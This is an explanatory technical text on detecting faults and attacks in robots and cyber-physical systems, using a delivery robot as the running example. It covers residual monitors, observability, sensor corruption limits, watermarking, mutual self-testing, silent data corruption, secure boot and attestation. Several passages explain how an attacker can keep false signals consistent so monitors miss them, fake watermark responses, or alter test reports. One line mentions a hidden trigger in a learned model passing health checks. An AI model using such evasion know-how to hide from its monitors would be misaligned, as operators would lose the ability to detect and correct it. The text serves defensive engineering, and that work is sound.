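The fault now shows in the command rather than the measured speed. A monitor that receives both can use the healthy model to predict that a command of 1.875 will produce 1.875 metres a second. The measured speed is 1.5, so the residual is −0.375, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.3 metres a second the robot would have lost without feedback. A monitor that only compares the measured speed with the target will have a residual of zero.

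Feedback is a serious obstacle for a detector that monitors only the controlled quantity, but a much smaller one if the detector has the command and a good model. Two papers support this distinction. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that faults are harder to detect under feedback, then uses residuals to detect predefined faults on a laboratory helicopter whose controller passes its command to the detector. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. (A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers monitor and control, usually over a network.) The faults it models affect the controlled system in a way that stays separate from the normal response, and the output residual is enough to detect them.

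If the monitor runs on a different computer, the command has to be sent there as well. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) points out that sending it can improve detection but requires a secure channel and may give an attacker more information.

Masking is dangerous because the controller can compensate for a fault only until the motor reaches its limit. Suppose the delivery robot's motor can take at most 30% more than the normal command. The controller can then mask a loss of up to 23% of the motor's output. With a 20% loss, the robot drives normally on level ground but has almost nothing in reserve, so it slows down on a gentle slope that a healthy robot would climb easily. The failure seems sudden, but the fault may have been developing for months.

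The way a robot recovers from small disturbances may also give warning of a fault. As a system nears instability, it takes longer to settle after each small disturbance, which is called critical slowing down. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) cites growing evidence that this happens in very different kinds of system, and uses it to monitor shifts in the stability of the controlled system as a whole. Under a simple integral controller, a robot whose motor had lost 20% of its effectiveness would take 25% longer to recover from each disturbance. This method needs no model of the motor, but the robot has to record many disturbances before it can measure a 25% change reliably, and the slowdown does not identify the cause.

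### Readings that fit more than one state

Some faults leave no evidence in the command either. Suppose the delivery robot is parked at an unknown position x, in metres along a street, and its only position sensor has an unknown constant error b, called a bias. The sensor reads:

y = x + b

If the reading is 10 metres, the robot may be at 10 metres with a working sensor, or at 8 metres with a sensor bias of 2 metres. Taking another thousand readings from the same position won't help the robot tell which, because they will all be 10 metres (apart from noise) in both cases.

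Control theory has a standard test for such problems. The state is the list of unknown quantities, here x and b. One matrix, A, describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and another, C, describes how the sensors respond to it. Neither x nor b changes while the robot is parked, so A is the identity matrix, which leaves the state as it is. The sensor adds the two quantities, so C is the row (1, 1). The observability matrix stacks C, CA, CA² and so on, with one block of rows for each time step. For two unknowns, two steps are enough:

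- first row, C: (1, 1)
- second row, CA: (1, 1)

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. The two rows here are identical, so the rank is 1. The robot has two unknowns and only one independent equation, so it cannot work out both. More steps only add copies of the same row. In any system of this kind, if the rank of the observability matrix is lower than the number of unknowns, different states produce identical readings.

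Driving the robot a known distance does not reveal a sensor that always reads 2 metres too high. If the robot moves forward 5 metres, the reading goes from 10 to 15 whether the robot started at 10 with a working sensor or at 8 with the faulty one. Driving would reveal a sensor that reads 20% too high, because the reading would rise by 6 metres instead of 5.

As with the compasses, a robot can detect a disagreement with a second position sensor and identify the faulty sensor with a third, but only if it assumes that at most one has failed. Three sensors give three equations for four unknowns (the position and three biases), so the rank is still too low to solve for all four. Readings of 10, 10 and 12 could mean that the robot is at 10 metres and the third sensor has a bias of 2, or that it is at 12 metres and the first two sensors both have a bias of −2.

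### When is a disturbance undetectable?

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a general condition for undetectability. They treat an attack as an unknown signal added to the system's physical behaviour, its sensor readings or both, and the same mathematics covers component failures. The attack is undetectable if the outputs it produces could also have come from the healthy system in some other initial state:

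output(starting state 1, with the attack) = output(starting state 2, with no attack), at all times

The biased position sensor meets this condition. A robot at 8 metres with a sensor bias of 2 metres produces the same output as a healthy robot at 10 metres. Because the readings are identical, any program that receives them must give the same answer in both cases, regardless of its algorithm or computing power.

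The condition is hard to satisfy because it must hold at all times. If the bias appears while the robot is parked, the reading jumps from 8 to 10, which could not happen on a healthy parked robot. Pasqualetti and colleagues distinguish between static monitors, which check each moment's readings separately, and dynamic monitors, which also check whether the readings change over time as the physics requires. They prove that a static monitor cannot detect any attack that acts only on the physical behaviour. To evade a dynamic monitor, the attacker has to keep the false signal consistent with the physics at every instant.

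An attacker with enough knowledge can create a fault that leaves the measurements looking normal. For example, someone could make the delivery robot drift sideways by 10 centimetres a second while subtracting the same drift from its position readings. The robot would leave its route, but its readings would match those of a robot driving straight. Pasqualetti and colleagues construct several such attacks in simulation, including one that steals water from a reservoir in a model of a city's water supply and one that destabilises a small power grid. They assume a worst-case attacker who knows the whole system and its state at every moment.

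Wear in a bearing is extremely unlikely to produce a signal that cancels its own effects on every sensor. Accidental faults mainly meet the condition in simpler cases, such as a bias that was there from the start or a fault in a part that no sensor responds to. A compromise can meet it in many more ways, because the attacker can design the signal to do so. This gives some support to Nyagudi's claim, but more for hostile code than for broken parts.

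The condition also assumes there is no noise. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that adding noise never makes an undetectable attack detectable, but it can mask an attack that would otherwise be detected, because an attacker can keep the false signal within the range of normal noise. Accidental faults can go undetected in the same way if they are small enough.

### How many sensors can be wrong?

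Detecting that something is wrong is easier than recovering the correct state. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) found that a system can never correct for an attack that corrupts half or more of its sensors. They put no limit on the size of the false readings and assumed only that the attacker controls the same set of sensors throughout.

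Suppose a robot has four position sensors, and two read 10 metres while the other two read 12. The robot may be at 10 metres and an attacker has corrupted the second pair, or it may be at 12 metres and the attacker has corrupted the first. Both explanations require exactly two corrupted sensors, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. With any number of sensors, an attacker who controls half can make that half produce the readings of a different state, and the robot cannot tell from the data which half is correct.

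With p sensors, a robot can correct at most p/2 − 1 errors, rounded up to a whole number. The limit is 0 for two sensors, 1 for three or four, and 2 for five. A robot with more errors than this may still detect that something is wrong. If an attacker controls three of four sensors and makes them read 12 while the fourth reads 10, the robot can detect the disagreement, but it will pick the wrong position if it trusts the majority.

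Fawzi and colleagues prove that "almost all" systems reach this maximum, meaning that a system whose matrices were filled with random numbers would have zero probability of being an exception. In such a system, every quantity eventually affects every sensor, but in a real robot the battery temperature may never affect the compass. The more useful form of the result counts the sensors whose readings would differ between two possible states. To correct for q bad sensors, this count must be greater than 2q for every pair of states. If only one of a delivery robot's 20 sensors, the GPS receiver, responds to its absolute position, the robot cannot correct for even one bad position reading.

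Feedback hides faults in the controlled quantity, but it can also help a monitor correct errors. Fawzi and colleagues show that if a local controller has trustworthy sensor readings, its designer can choose the feedback so that a remote monitor can correct the maximum possible number of errors, while still choosing almost freely how quickly the system responds. The feedback links quantities that were previously independent, so a change in one shows up in more of the sensors.

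One way to find the bad sensors is to look for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain all the readings, but the number of possible sets doubles with each added sensor. Even checking how many errors a given system can correct may require a rank calculation for every set, or about a billion calculations for 30 sensors. Fawzi and colleagues propose a method fast enough to be practical, which minimises the total size of the supposed errors instead of the number of bad sensors. This method needs a stricter condition to guarantee the right answer, so it may correct fewer errors.

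### Disturbing the robot on purpose

The methods so far are passive, meaning the monitor uses only the signals that normal operation produces. Active fault diagnosis adds a test signal, called an auxiliary signal, to the robot's commands and checks the response. In *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization*, Noom, Soloviev and colleagues (2024) give masking as a reason for doing this, because a feedback-controlled system can produce normal commands and outputs despite a fault.

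The delivery robot's weak motor shows what a test signal adds. A command of 1.875 at a speed of 1.5 metres a second may mean that the motor has lost 20% of its effectiveness. It may also mean that the motor is healthy and a steady slope is costing the robot 0.375 metres a second:

- weak motor: 0.8 × 1.875 = 1.5
- slope: 1 × 1.875 − 0.375 = 1.5

At a constant speed the robot has one equation and two unknowns, the motor's strength and the slope, just as the parked robot had one equation for its position and bias. The robot can get a second equation by briefly adding 0.5 to the command and measuring the speed before the controller can correct it. The speed rises by 0.5 metres a second if the motor is healthy and the robot is on a slope, but by only 0.4 if the motor is weak and the ground is level.

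How well this works depends on the size of the pulse. If the speed measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres a second, and the robot considers the two explanations equally likely, it will choose the wrong one 16% of the time after a single pulse of 0.5. Doubling the pulse to 1.0 reduces the error rate to 2.3%. Four pulses of 0.5 give the same error rate but take longer. Customers and pedestrians may object to a robot that keeps lurching forward, so the designer has to balance the accuracy of the diagnosis against its speed and the disturbance it causes.

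Noom and colleagues automate this choice. Their software holds several models of the robot, such as one for each possible fault, and a probability for each. After each measurement it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and picks the next input to make a wrong diagnosis as unlikely as possible. Calculating that probability exactly is very slow. Noom and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it took 7.5 hours to plan the inputs for three simple models, even with only three input values to choose from. They therefore minimise an upper bound on it:

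probability of a wrong diagnosis ≤ sum, over each pair of models, of √(P₁ × P₂) × exp(−d)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the current probabilities of the two models, and d measures how far apart their predicted outputs are relative to the noise. For the weak motor and the slope, d is 0.5 with the small pulse and 2 with the large one, which gives bounds of 30% and 7%. The true values are 16% and 2.3%. The bound overstates the risk, but it ranks the two pulses correctly, and the software can calculate it much faster than the true value. In simulations that included feedback-controlled systems, Noom and colleagues' method balanced accuracy, number of measurements and computing time better than earlier methods.

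Other methods aim to guarantee detection. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) describes a 2004 method by Campbell and Nikoukhah that designs a test signal guaranteed to reveal a fault if the uncertainties stay within known limits. The method handles only one healthy model and one faulty model. Such guarantees usually require stronger test signals, because the signal must work even in the worst case.

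A badly chosen input signal can take far longer to reveal a fault than a good one. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) compared 196 constant inputs for detecting one particular fault. Detection took a single step with the best inputs, but more than 42 steps with the worst. The designer therefore needs a fairly good idea of the fault before choosing the input, so faults that nobody has listed remain a problem.

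One way to limit the disturbance from test signals is to send them only when there is reason to suspect a fault. Ducard (2015) designed such a system for small unmanned aircraft and tried it in simulation. A passive residual monitor runs all the time, and if a residual grows, the system sends test signals to the actuators (the motors that move the control surfaces) to find the faulty one. However, a fault that produces no residual will never trigger the test.

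### Watermarks

Physical watermarking uses a similar idea against attackers. In a replay attack, someone records a robot's normal sensor readings and later plays them back in place of the real ones, so that the monitor receives perfectly healthy data while the attacker interferes with the robot. To prevent this, the controller adds small random changes, the watermark, to its commands. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) writes the result as:

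next state = A × current state + B × watermark + noise

Here A again describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how it responds to the watermark. Genuine readings will contain the robot's response to the current watermark. The monitor can look for the mismatch that arises when a recording contains the response to an old watermark instead.

Suppose the delivery robot's speed normally fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres a second, and the watermark adds random changes with a standard deviation of 0.05, to which the robot responds at once. The monitor multiplies each speed fluctuation by the watermark change added at that moment, then averages the results. The average will be positive for genuine readings and close to zero for a recording. At ten readings a second, the monitor needs about 12.5 seconds of data before the expected difference between the two averages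 is five times the standard deviation of the average for a recording. Halving the watermark's standard deviation raises this to about 43 seconds.

The watermark disturbs the robot's motion all the time, whether or not anyone attacks it. In this example, the larger watermark increases the variance of the robot's speed by 25% and the smaller one by about 6%. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) measures the loss of performance with a standard score in control engineering that penalises deviations from the target and control effort, then looks for the watermark that best balances control against detection. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) generates the watermark from delayed feedback instead of adding independent noise. In its one example, the detection rate and the loss of performance were comparable to, if not better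 than, those of conventional watermarks, but the method is much harder to analyse.

### What test signals cannot reveal

Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that adding a test signal does not make any undetectable attack in their model detectable. In a linear system, the output is the sum of the response to the attack and the response to the test signal. An attack whose contribution looks like the effect of a different starting state will therefore still look that way when a test signal is added. The attacker does not need to know the test signal. The parked robot's biased position sensor is a simple example, because a known movement changes the reading by the same amount with or without the bias.

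Watermarks catch replay attacks because the replayed sensor readings lack the response to the new watermark. Similarly, a test pulse reveals a weak motor because the effect of the fault is proportional to the command. But an attack that adds a carefully designed false signal to the genuine readings leaves the response to the watermark intact, so the watermark does not reveal it. Active testing therefore works for faults and attacks that change how the robot responds, but not for those that add something the sensors cannot distinguish from a legitimate state.

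A designer can make undetectable attacks harder to carry out. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* combines two detectors, so an attack must avoid both to stay hidden. The paper describes this as demanding, especially under feedback, but does not rule it out. Adding a sensor that responds to the hidden quantity is often more effective, because it changes the equations themselves. For example, a painted marker at a known spot on the pavement would let the robot use its camera to detect a bias in its position sensor.

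Test signals are also of limited use against dormant faults, because the test has to create the conditions that activate the fault. For example, a pulse to the motor will not reveal that the robot's firmware is going to ignore the stop command next month. Watermarking works only while the attacker cannot predict the watermark. If the controller that generates it is compromised, hostile code there can read the watermark and fake the correct response.

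## Why can a faulty or compromised unit not be trusted to test itself?

When a computer tests itself, any fault in the computer can also affect the test. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, worked out what tests can prove under this condition, and published the work as a paper in 1967. Engineers call their model the PMC model, after their initials. It treats a system as a set of units that test one another. A result of 0 means that the tester found the other unit healthy, and a result of 1 means that it found a fault. The model has two rules:

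- A healthy tester always gives the correct result.
- A faulty tester may give either result, whatever the condition of the unit it tests.

*A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues et al., 2022) notes that the model assumes no malicious components but allows a faulty unit to produce any output. The model's results therefore apply to a compromised unit as well as a broken one.

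### One, two and three units

Suppose the delivery robot's navigation computer tests itself and reports 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. A healthy computer always reports 0, but a faulty one may report either. The robot should act on a 1, because only a faulty computer can report it. Under these rules, a 0 doesn't show whether the computer is healthy.

The rules describe the worst case, and a pass is usually some evidence against an accidental fault. If 1% of such computers are faulty and the self-test detects 90% of the faults, a computer that passes has only about a 0.1% chance of being faulty. But if an attacker has taken over 1% of the computers and makes them all pass, a computer that passes still has a 1% chance of being compromised.

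A second unit helps, but not enough. Suppose the navigation computer and the motor controller test each other, and at most one of them is faulty:

| Navigation computer's result for the motor controller | Motor controller's result for the navigation computer | Faulty unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 0 | 1 | Navigation computer |
| 1 | 0 | Motor controller |
| 1 | 1 | Either one |

In the last row, each unit reports that the other is faulty. Only one report is true, but the results could be exactly the same if the other unit were the faulty one.

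A third unit, such as a separate safety computer, settles the matter. Call the navigation computer A, the motor controller B and the safety computer C. They test in a ring, so A tests B, B tests C and C tests A. Three results with two possible values each give eight patterns:

| A's result for B | B's result for C | C's result for A | Faulty unit, if there is at most one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
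| 0 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | C |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | C |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Impossible with one fault |

A 0 followed immediately by a 1 around the ring identifies the faulty unit. In the second row, B passes C, and then C reports a fault in A. If C were the faulty unit, B would be healthy and would have reported the fault. So C is healthy, and its report on A is correct.

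This reasoning fails if two units are faulty. Suppose A and B are faulty and C is healthy. C correctly reports a fault in A, but the other two results can be anything. If A passes B, and B reports a fault in C, the pattern is 0, 1, 1, and the table identifies C, the only healthy unit, as faulty. An attacker who controlled A and B could produce this pattern deliberately. If all three units are faulty, they can all pass one another, and the robot will appear healthy.

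### Diagnosing several faults

Suppose up to t units may be faulty. Preparata and colleagues proved that the test results can always identify all of them only if:

- the system has at least 2t + 1 units, and
- at least t other units test each unit.

With fewer than 2t + 1 units, where t is the maximum number of faulty units, half of them could be faulty. For example, two of four units might be faulty. If the units split into two pairs, and the units in each pair pass each other but report faults in both units of the other pair, the test results can't show which pair is faulty. Fawzi and colleagues found the same limit for sensors, where an attacker who corrupts half of them can make the true state impossible to identify.

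A unit needs at least t testers because all of its testers might be faulty. Suppose again that up to two units may be faulty, and that only A tests B. If A is faulty, its report on B is worthless. B may be healthy, which makes one fault in total, or faulty, which makes two. Both are within the limit, and no other unit has tested B. The number of tests therefore grows quickly with the number of faults:

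| Faults to identify | Fewest units | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 |

Meeting both conditions does not guarantee a diagnosis. Suppose A and B test each other, A also tests C, and C tests neither. With three units and one tester for each, the system meets both conditions for one fault. But if A and B report faults in each other and A passes C, the faulty unit could be either A or B. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that the two conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other, as in the ring of three.

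A repair shop needs fewer tests than a system that must identify all its faults at once, because the shop can find one faulty unit, replace it and test again. For 14 units with up to six faults, Preparata and colleagues give a design for one-at-a-time repair with 24 tests, whereas finding all the faults at once would take at least 84. A robot out on a delivery has no spare units, so it needs the larger number of tests or has to wait until it returns to the depot.

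*The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (2025) still uses the same rules for large computers with many processors. Under these rules, each test is assumed to be complete, meaning that a healthy tester will find any fault in the unit it tests. A robot is harder to diagnose because real tests miss dormant faults, so a healthy safety computer may pass a motor controller that fails the next day.

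Other researchers consider the rule for faulty testers too pessimistic. *A Local Diagnosis Algorithm for Hypercube-like Networks under the BGM Diagnosis Model* (2021) assumes that a faulty unit always fails its test, even if the tester is faulty too, because the test compares the unit's responses with the expected ones and at least one is likely to differ. Under this assumption, any unit that passes is fault-free, and three faulty units in a ring would all report faults in one another instead of appearing perfect. The assumption is plausible if the tester and the tested unit have unrelated accidental faults, but much less so if they have the same fault, because the actual and expected responses may then be wrong in the same way. An attacker who controls the tester can also make it pass a faulty unit.

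### Processors that miscompute without an error signal

A self-test that runs on the same processor as the system it tests can share its faults. Many checks assume that a broken processor will crash or freeze, which a watchdog can detect. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021), a paper from Google, describes most system software as relying on this assumption. It also reports computational errors that contradicted the assumption and that manufacturing tests had not detected. Engineers call the result silent data corruption, because the program finishes normally with a wrong answer.

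*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta. A program that decompressed files first calculated each file's size and skipped any file whose size was zero. Some files with valid contents went missing. Engineers from several teams added logging at every step and found one machine that occasionally returned zero for sizes that should have been larger. Its system and kernel logs were clean, and the health monitoring showed nothing wrong.

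The engineers eventually traced the problem to a single core, number 59. When it calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 and dropped the decimals, the answer was always 0 instead of 156. It also gave 0 for the power of 68, but it gave the correct answers for the powers of 52 (142) and 78 (1,692).

Most of the delivery robot's self-checks would pass on a core like this. Its heartbeats would arrive on time, and the checksum of its stored program would be correct because the program was intact. A built-in test that happened to use 52 would also pass. Repeating each calculation on the same core and comparing the answers would not reveal the fault, because core 59 gave the same wrong answer every time. The robot could detect the fault by repeating the calculation on a different core and comparing the two answers.

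Dixit and colleagues found hundreds of processors with such faults after testing hundreds of thousands of machines. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, compared with the 100 to 500 or fewer that the industry expects. About 1,000 per million cause silent corruption. The rate of silent corruption ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of computer, and Mitra and colleagues describe these figures as lower bounds because their own tests miss some cases.

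In tests of processors already known to corrupt data, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,220 hours. For defective AI chips running real training jobs, the median was about one every 1,090 hours. These rates are far higher than the rate of random errors caused by radiation, which earlier research on the subject mostly studied. A processor that gives one wrong answer every 50 days of continuous work can easily pass a test lasting a few minutes.

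Mitra and colleagues also recorded how Google found the defective machines of one widely used type. A few days of testing before the machines entered service found only 12% of the defective ones, and further tests in service found 29%, so hardware tests found 41% in total. Monitoring for suspicious events found another 49%, and checks that software teams had built into important services found the last 10%. These figures cover every kind of defect, including ones that cause crashes, and exclude defective machines that nobody has found yet. For silent corruption alone, the share that tests find could be lower.

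Testing a new processor thoroughly would not solve the problem either, because some defects only appear later. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the manufacturers for analysis. Of these, 29% failed tests that they had passed when new. The manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in another 36%, although some of those chips may have been healthy or had design bugs.

All these figures come from data centres, and the processors in robots may be more or less reliable. If the rate of 1,000 per million applied, a fleet of 1,000 delivery robots with one processor each would contain about one processor that silently corrupts data. Meta (2025) reports that silent errors can go unnoticed for long periods and that tracing them to a particular device takes extensive engineering and costly monitoring. A company with a small fleet would have far less data for spotting a machine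 that behaves differently from the rest.

### Two units with the same software: Ariane 5 flight 501

A second processor protects against a defect in one chip, but not against a defect in software that both processors run. The European rocket Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, which measured its motion and orientation. The units had identical hardware and software, and one ran as a backup while the other was active. On 4 June 1996, during the rocket's first flight, Flight 501, both units shut down about 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

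The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to software reused from Ariane 4. The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. This had been safe on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster, and the value became too large. The calculation was part of a function for aligning the units before launch, and it served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

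Self-detection worked in the narrow sense that each unit detected the error, declared a failure and stopped its processor. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, so they expected the other unit to still be working. But the backup had stopped a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

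In the PMC model's terms, the rocket had two units, both faulty. Having the units test each other before launch would not have revealed the fault, because it was dormant until the value grew too large. A third identical unit would also have failed. The rule of 2t + 1 units is therefore useful only if the designer knows how many units one cause can disable, and a shared software defect may disable all of them.

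*ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019), a draft guide to threats against robots, cites the inquiry for an example of a component that accidentally sends incorrect data, and recommends that components always validate the messages they receive. Such a check might have stopped the main computer from using the diagnostic data, but the rocket would still have had no working source of orientation.

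### When an attacker controls the report

A worn or defective part affects its self-test by accident and may well fail it, whereas an attacker who controls a unit can make the unit pass. For example, the delivery robot's altered firmware could respond correctly to every health query until the date it is set to act. A hidden trigger in a learned model could have the same effect.

The attacker may also control reports from other units. The PMC model assumes that the test results reach whoever interprets them. Duarte and colleagues explain that in the original version, this is a central entity outside the system. Suppose the delivery robot's three units test one another in a ring, but only the navigation computer has a radio link to the operator. If an attacker compromises the navigation computer, the safety computer will correctly report a fault, but the navigation computer can change the pattern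 from 0, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 0 before sending it on. The attacker then needs to control only one of the three units to hide the compromise completely. If each unit signs its results with its own secret key, the operator can recognise an altered report. The navigation computer could still withhold the reports, but the operator would at least know they were missing.

False data can do harm without looking abnormal. Moulard and colleagues describe a robot that follows a person at a speed proportional to the distance between them. A malicious tracking component from an outside supplier can report that the person is very far away, and the robot may accelerate into them. The message has the right format, and the reported distance may be within the permitted range.

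### Secure boot

Secure boot is a way to stop a computer from starting altered software. It depends on a digital signature, a number that the software's developer calculates from the program and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. On the delivery robot, the process could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores a small start-up program and a public key in memory that nobody can change later.
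2. When the robot starts, the processor runs this program first. It checks the signature of the next program, the bootloader.
3. If the signature is valid, the bootloader runs and checks the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system checks the navigation software and the other applications.
5. If any signature is invalid, the robot refuses to start or loads an older approved version.

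The fixed start-up program is the root of trust, because the process relies on it without checking it. A successful start proves that the holder of the private key approved each program and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program is safe.

Signing a robot's programs also does not protect its other files. Moulard and colleagues note that robots usually store their joint limits in a file, and that an attacker who removed those limits could destroy the robot. Secure boot would not detect the change unless the designer had included that file in the checks, because the programs that read it would be unchanged.

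### Remote attestation

With secure boot, the robot checks its own software. Remote attestation lets an outside computer, such as the company's server, check which software the robot has loaded. It uses a cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum for which nobody can feasibly find a second program with the same value. It also uses a separate security chip, often a trusted platform module (TPM), which stores secret keys and keeps a running record of the hashes in a protected register. The process has five steps:

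1. Before each program starts, the program before it calculates its hash and sends the hash to the TPM.
2. The TPM combines this hash with the value already in the register.
3. The server sends the robot a random number that it has never used before.
4. The TPM signs the register value and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. The server checks the signature and the random number, then compares the register value with the one that the approved software should produce.

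The second step uses this formula:

new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the next program)

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If someone has altered the navigation software, the operating system sends the altered software's hash to the TPM before running it, so the register already reflects the change by the time that software could interfere. Anything the software adds afterwards will change the value again, but will not produce the expected one. The random number prevents the replay of an old report, much as a watermark prevents the replay of old sensor readings.

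A correct report proves that a device with this key loaded these programs, in this order, when it last started, but the programs may still have defects. The inertial units on Ariane 5 would have passed this check because they had exactly the software their designers approved. The machine with the faulty core 59 would also have passed, as long as the core calculated the hashes and other values correctly.

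The report also describes the software only as it was when it loaded. If an attacker later overflows an unchecked buffer and takes over the navigation program in memory, the register still holds the expected value. Restarting the robot may remove the attacker, but it leaves the vulnerability in place.

Whether these defences would work depends on how the altered firmware got into the delivery robot. If it came in a hacked update and the attacker did not have the private key, secure boot would reject it. If a corrupt supplier built it in from the start, secure boot would accept the supplier's valid signature, and the server would accept the hash because the supplier would have provided the expected value.

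The motor controller poses a further problem because it has its own processor. If the main computer only requests a hash of the controller's firmware, the compromised unit is again testing itself, and altered firmware can return the hash of the original. To avoid this, the motor controller needs its own root of trust, or the main computer has to load approved firmware into it at every start.

A security assessment can therefore cover one part of a robot well and leave others unchecked. In *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, DiLuoffo and Michalson (2021) looked for existing measures of trust that covered a whole robot, including its hardware, software, learned components and suppliers, and found none. In one of their examples, the core of an operating system passed a demanding security evaluation that did not cover the device drivers or the applications that would run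 on it in a working system.

### Detecting an attack from the robot's behaviour

Some attacks that pass both checks still change how the robot moves or how its components communicate. A detector that monitors this behaviour does not need to know what code is running:

| Problem | Secure boot | Remote attestation | Monitoring of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware without a valid signature | Blocks it | Detects it if it loads | Can detect it once it acts |
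| Altered firmware signed by a corrupt supplier | Misses it | Misses it | Can detect it once it acts |
| A program that an attacker takes over while it is running | Misses it | Misses it | Can detect it if behaviour changes |
| A processor that miscomputes | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | Can detect it if behaviour changes |

Bezemskij, Loukas and colleagues, in *Detecting cyber-physical threats in an autonomous robotic vehicle using Bayesian Networks*, tested this approach on a small wheeled robot they had built. Their detector used 17 data sources. Four described the robot's internal communication, such as the rate of messages on its network, and the other 13 were physical, including battery voltage, compass bearing, distances to nearby objects and readings from the four motors.

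The robot faced three kinds of attack as it drove to a destination while random elements diverted it from its path. In the first, an attacker replayed old data over its radio link. In the second, a hostile device, supposedly planted by a supplier, compromised the robot from inside by adding traffic to its internal network. In the third, an extrinsic threat, a magnet disturbed the compass.

To detect attacks, the software first learned what was normal for each data source, including its range, its typical spread and how often it strayed from the average. It treated every source as a stream of numbers, with no information about what they meant. It then marked new data as normal or abnormal. A Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of events depend on one another, used these marks to estimate whether the robot was behaving normally, under a cyber attack or under a physical attack.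 Training used 70% of the data and testing used the other 30%.

Bezemskij and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen normal sample. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Performance was very high for the cyber attacks and a little lower for the magnet and for normal driving. They attribute the lower results to noise from the robot's changing movements. When they removed the physical data, the detector recognised cyber attacks as well as before, but its performance on the magnet and on normal driving fell. When they used only the physical data, it recognised the magnet slightly better than with all 17 sources, so additional data can evidently act as noise.

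These results are encouraging, but the Bayesian network was tested only on kinds of attack it had already learned. It needs labelled examples of each kind, so the experiment does not show how well it would recognise a new kind. The method also worked well only at one sample a second, because the data sources were not precisely synchronised. At 1.5 metres a second, the delivery robot would travel 1.5 metres between samples.

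Bezemskij's doctoral thesis on the same robot, *Detecting Cyber-Physical Threats Against Autonomous Robotic Systems in Routine Missions* (2017), also included a broken wheel as an example of an ordinary failure. This is useful because a robot limited to the labels "normal", "cyber attack" and "physical attack" cannot classify a broken wheel correctly. Bezemskij describes the detection method as promising for most of the attacks. He limits it to routine missions, where large departures from past behaviour are likely to indicate a problem, and acknowledges that it may be less accurate than a detector built for one particular robot or attack because it ignores the meaning of the sensor data.

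### An attacker inside a military vehicle

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment tested a larger vehicle against a more dangerous kind of attacker. In *Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles*, Kaasen, Grov and colleagues assumed that an adversary had compromised one of the vehicle's components before the mission began, perhaps through a supplier. Defences that keep intruders out are of little use against such an attacker.

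The vehicle, Tor, is a tracked machine with a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour. One of its computers runs the manufacturer's software and controls the motors and brakes, and another runs the sensors and the autonomous driving software. They communicate through ROS 2. A component with permission to publish on a ROS 2 message channel can send false commands on it, and the components that receive them will treat them as genuine.

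Kaasen and colleagues tried several attacks in a simulator, then ran some on the vehicle from a computer connected to its internal network. Most succeeded. Flooding the network with traffic cut the connection to the operator's remote control, and false commands shut down the generator, triggered the emergency stop and applied the brakes. In the simulator, the driving software received no indication that the brake command was false and kept sending drive commands. Some protections did work. For example, the manufacturer's software ignored drive commands while the brakes were on, which prevented damage to the motors.

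The researchers recorded the network traffic during simulated attacks, then labelled 317,000 data packets as malicious and 18,000 as normal. They trained a decision tree, which classifies data through a series of simple checks, on 70% of the packets and tested it on the rest. It missed less than 1% of the malicious packets and raised false alarms on about 5% of the normal ones.

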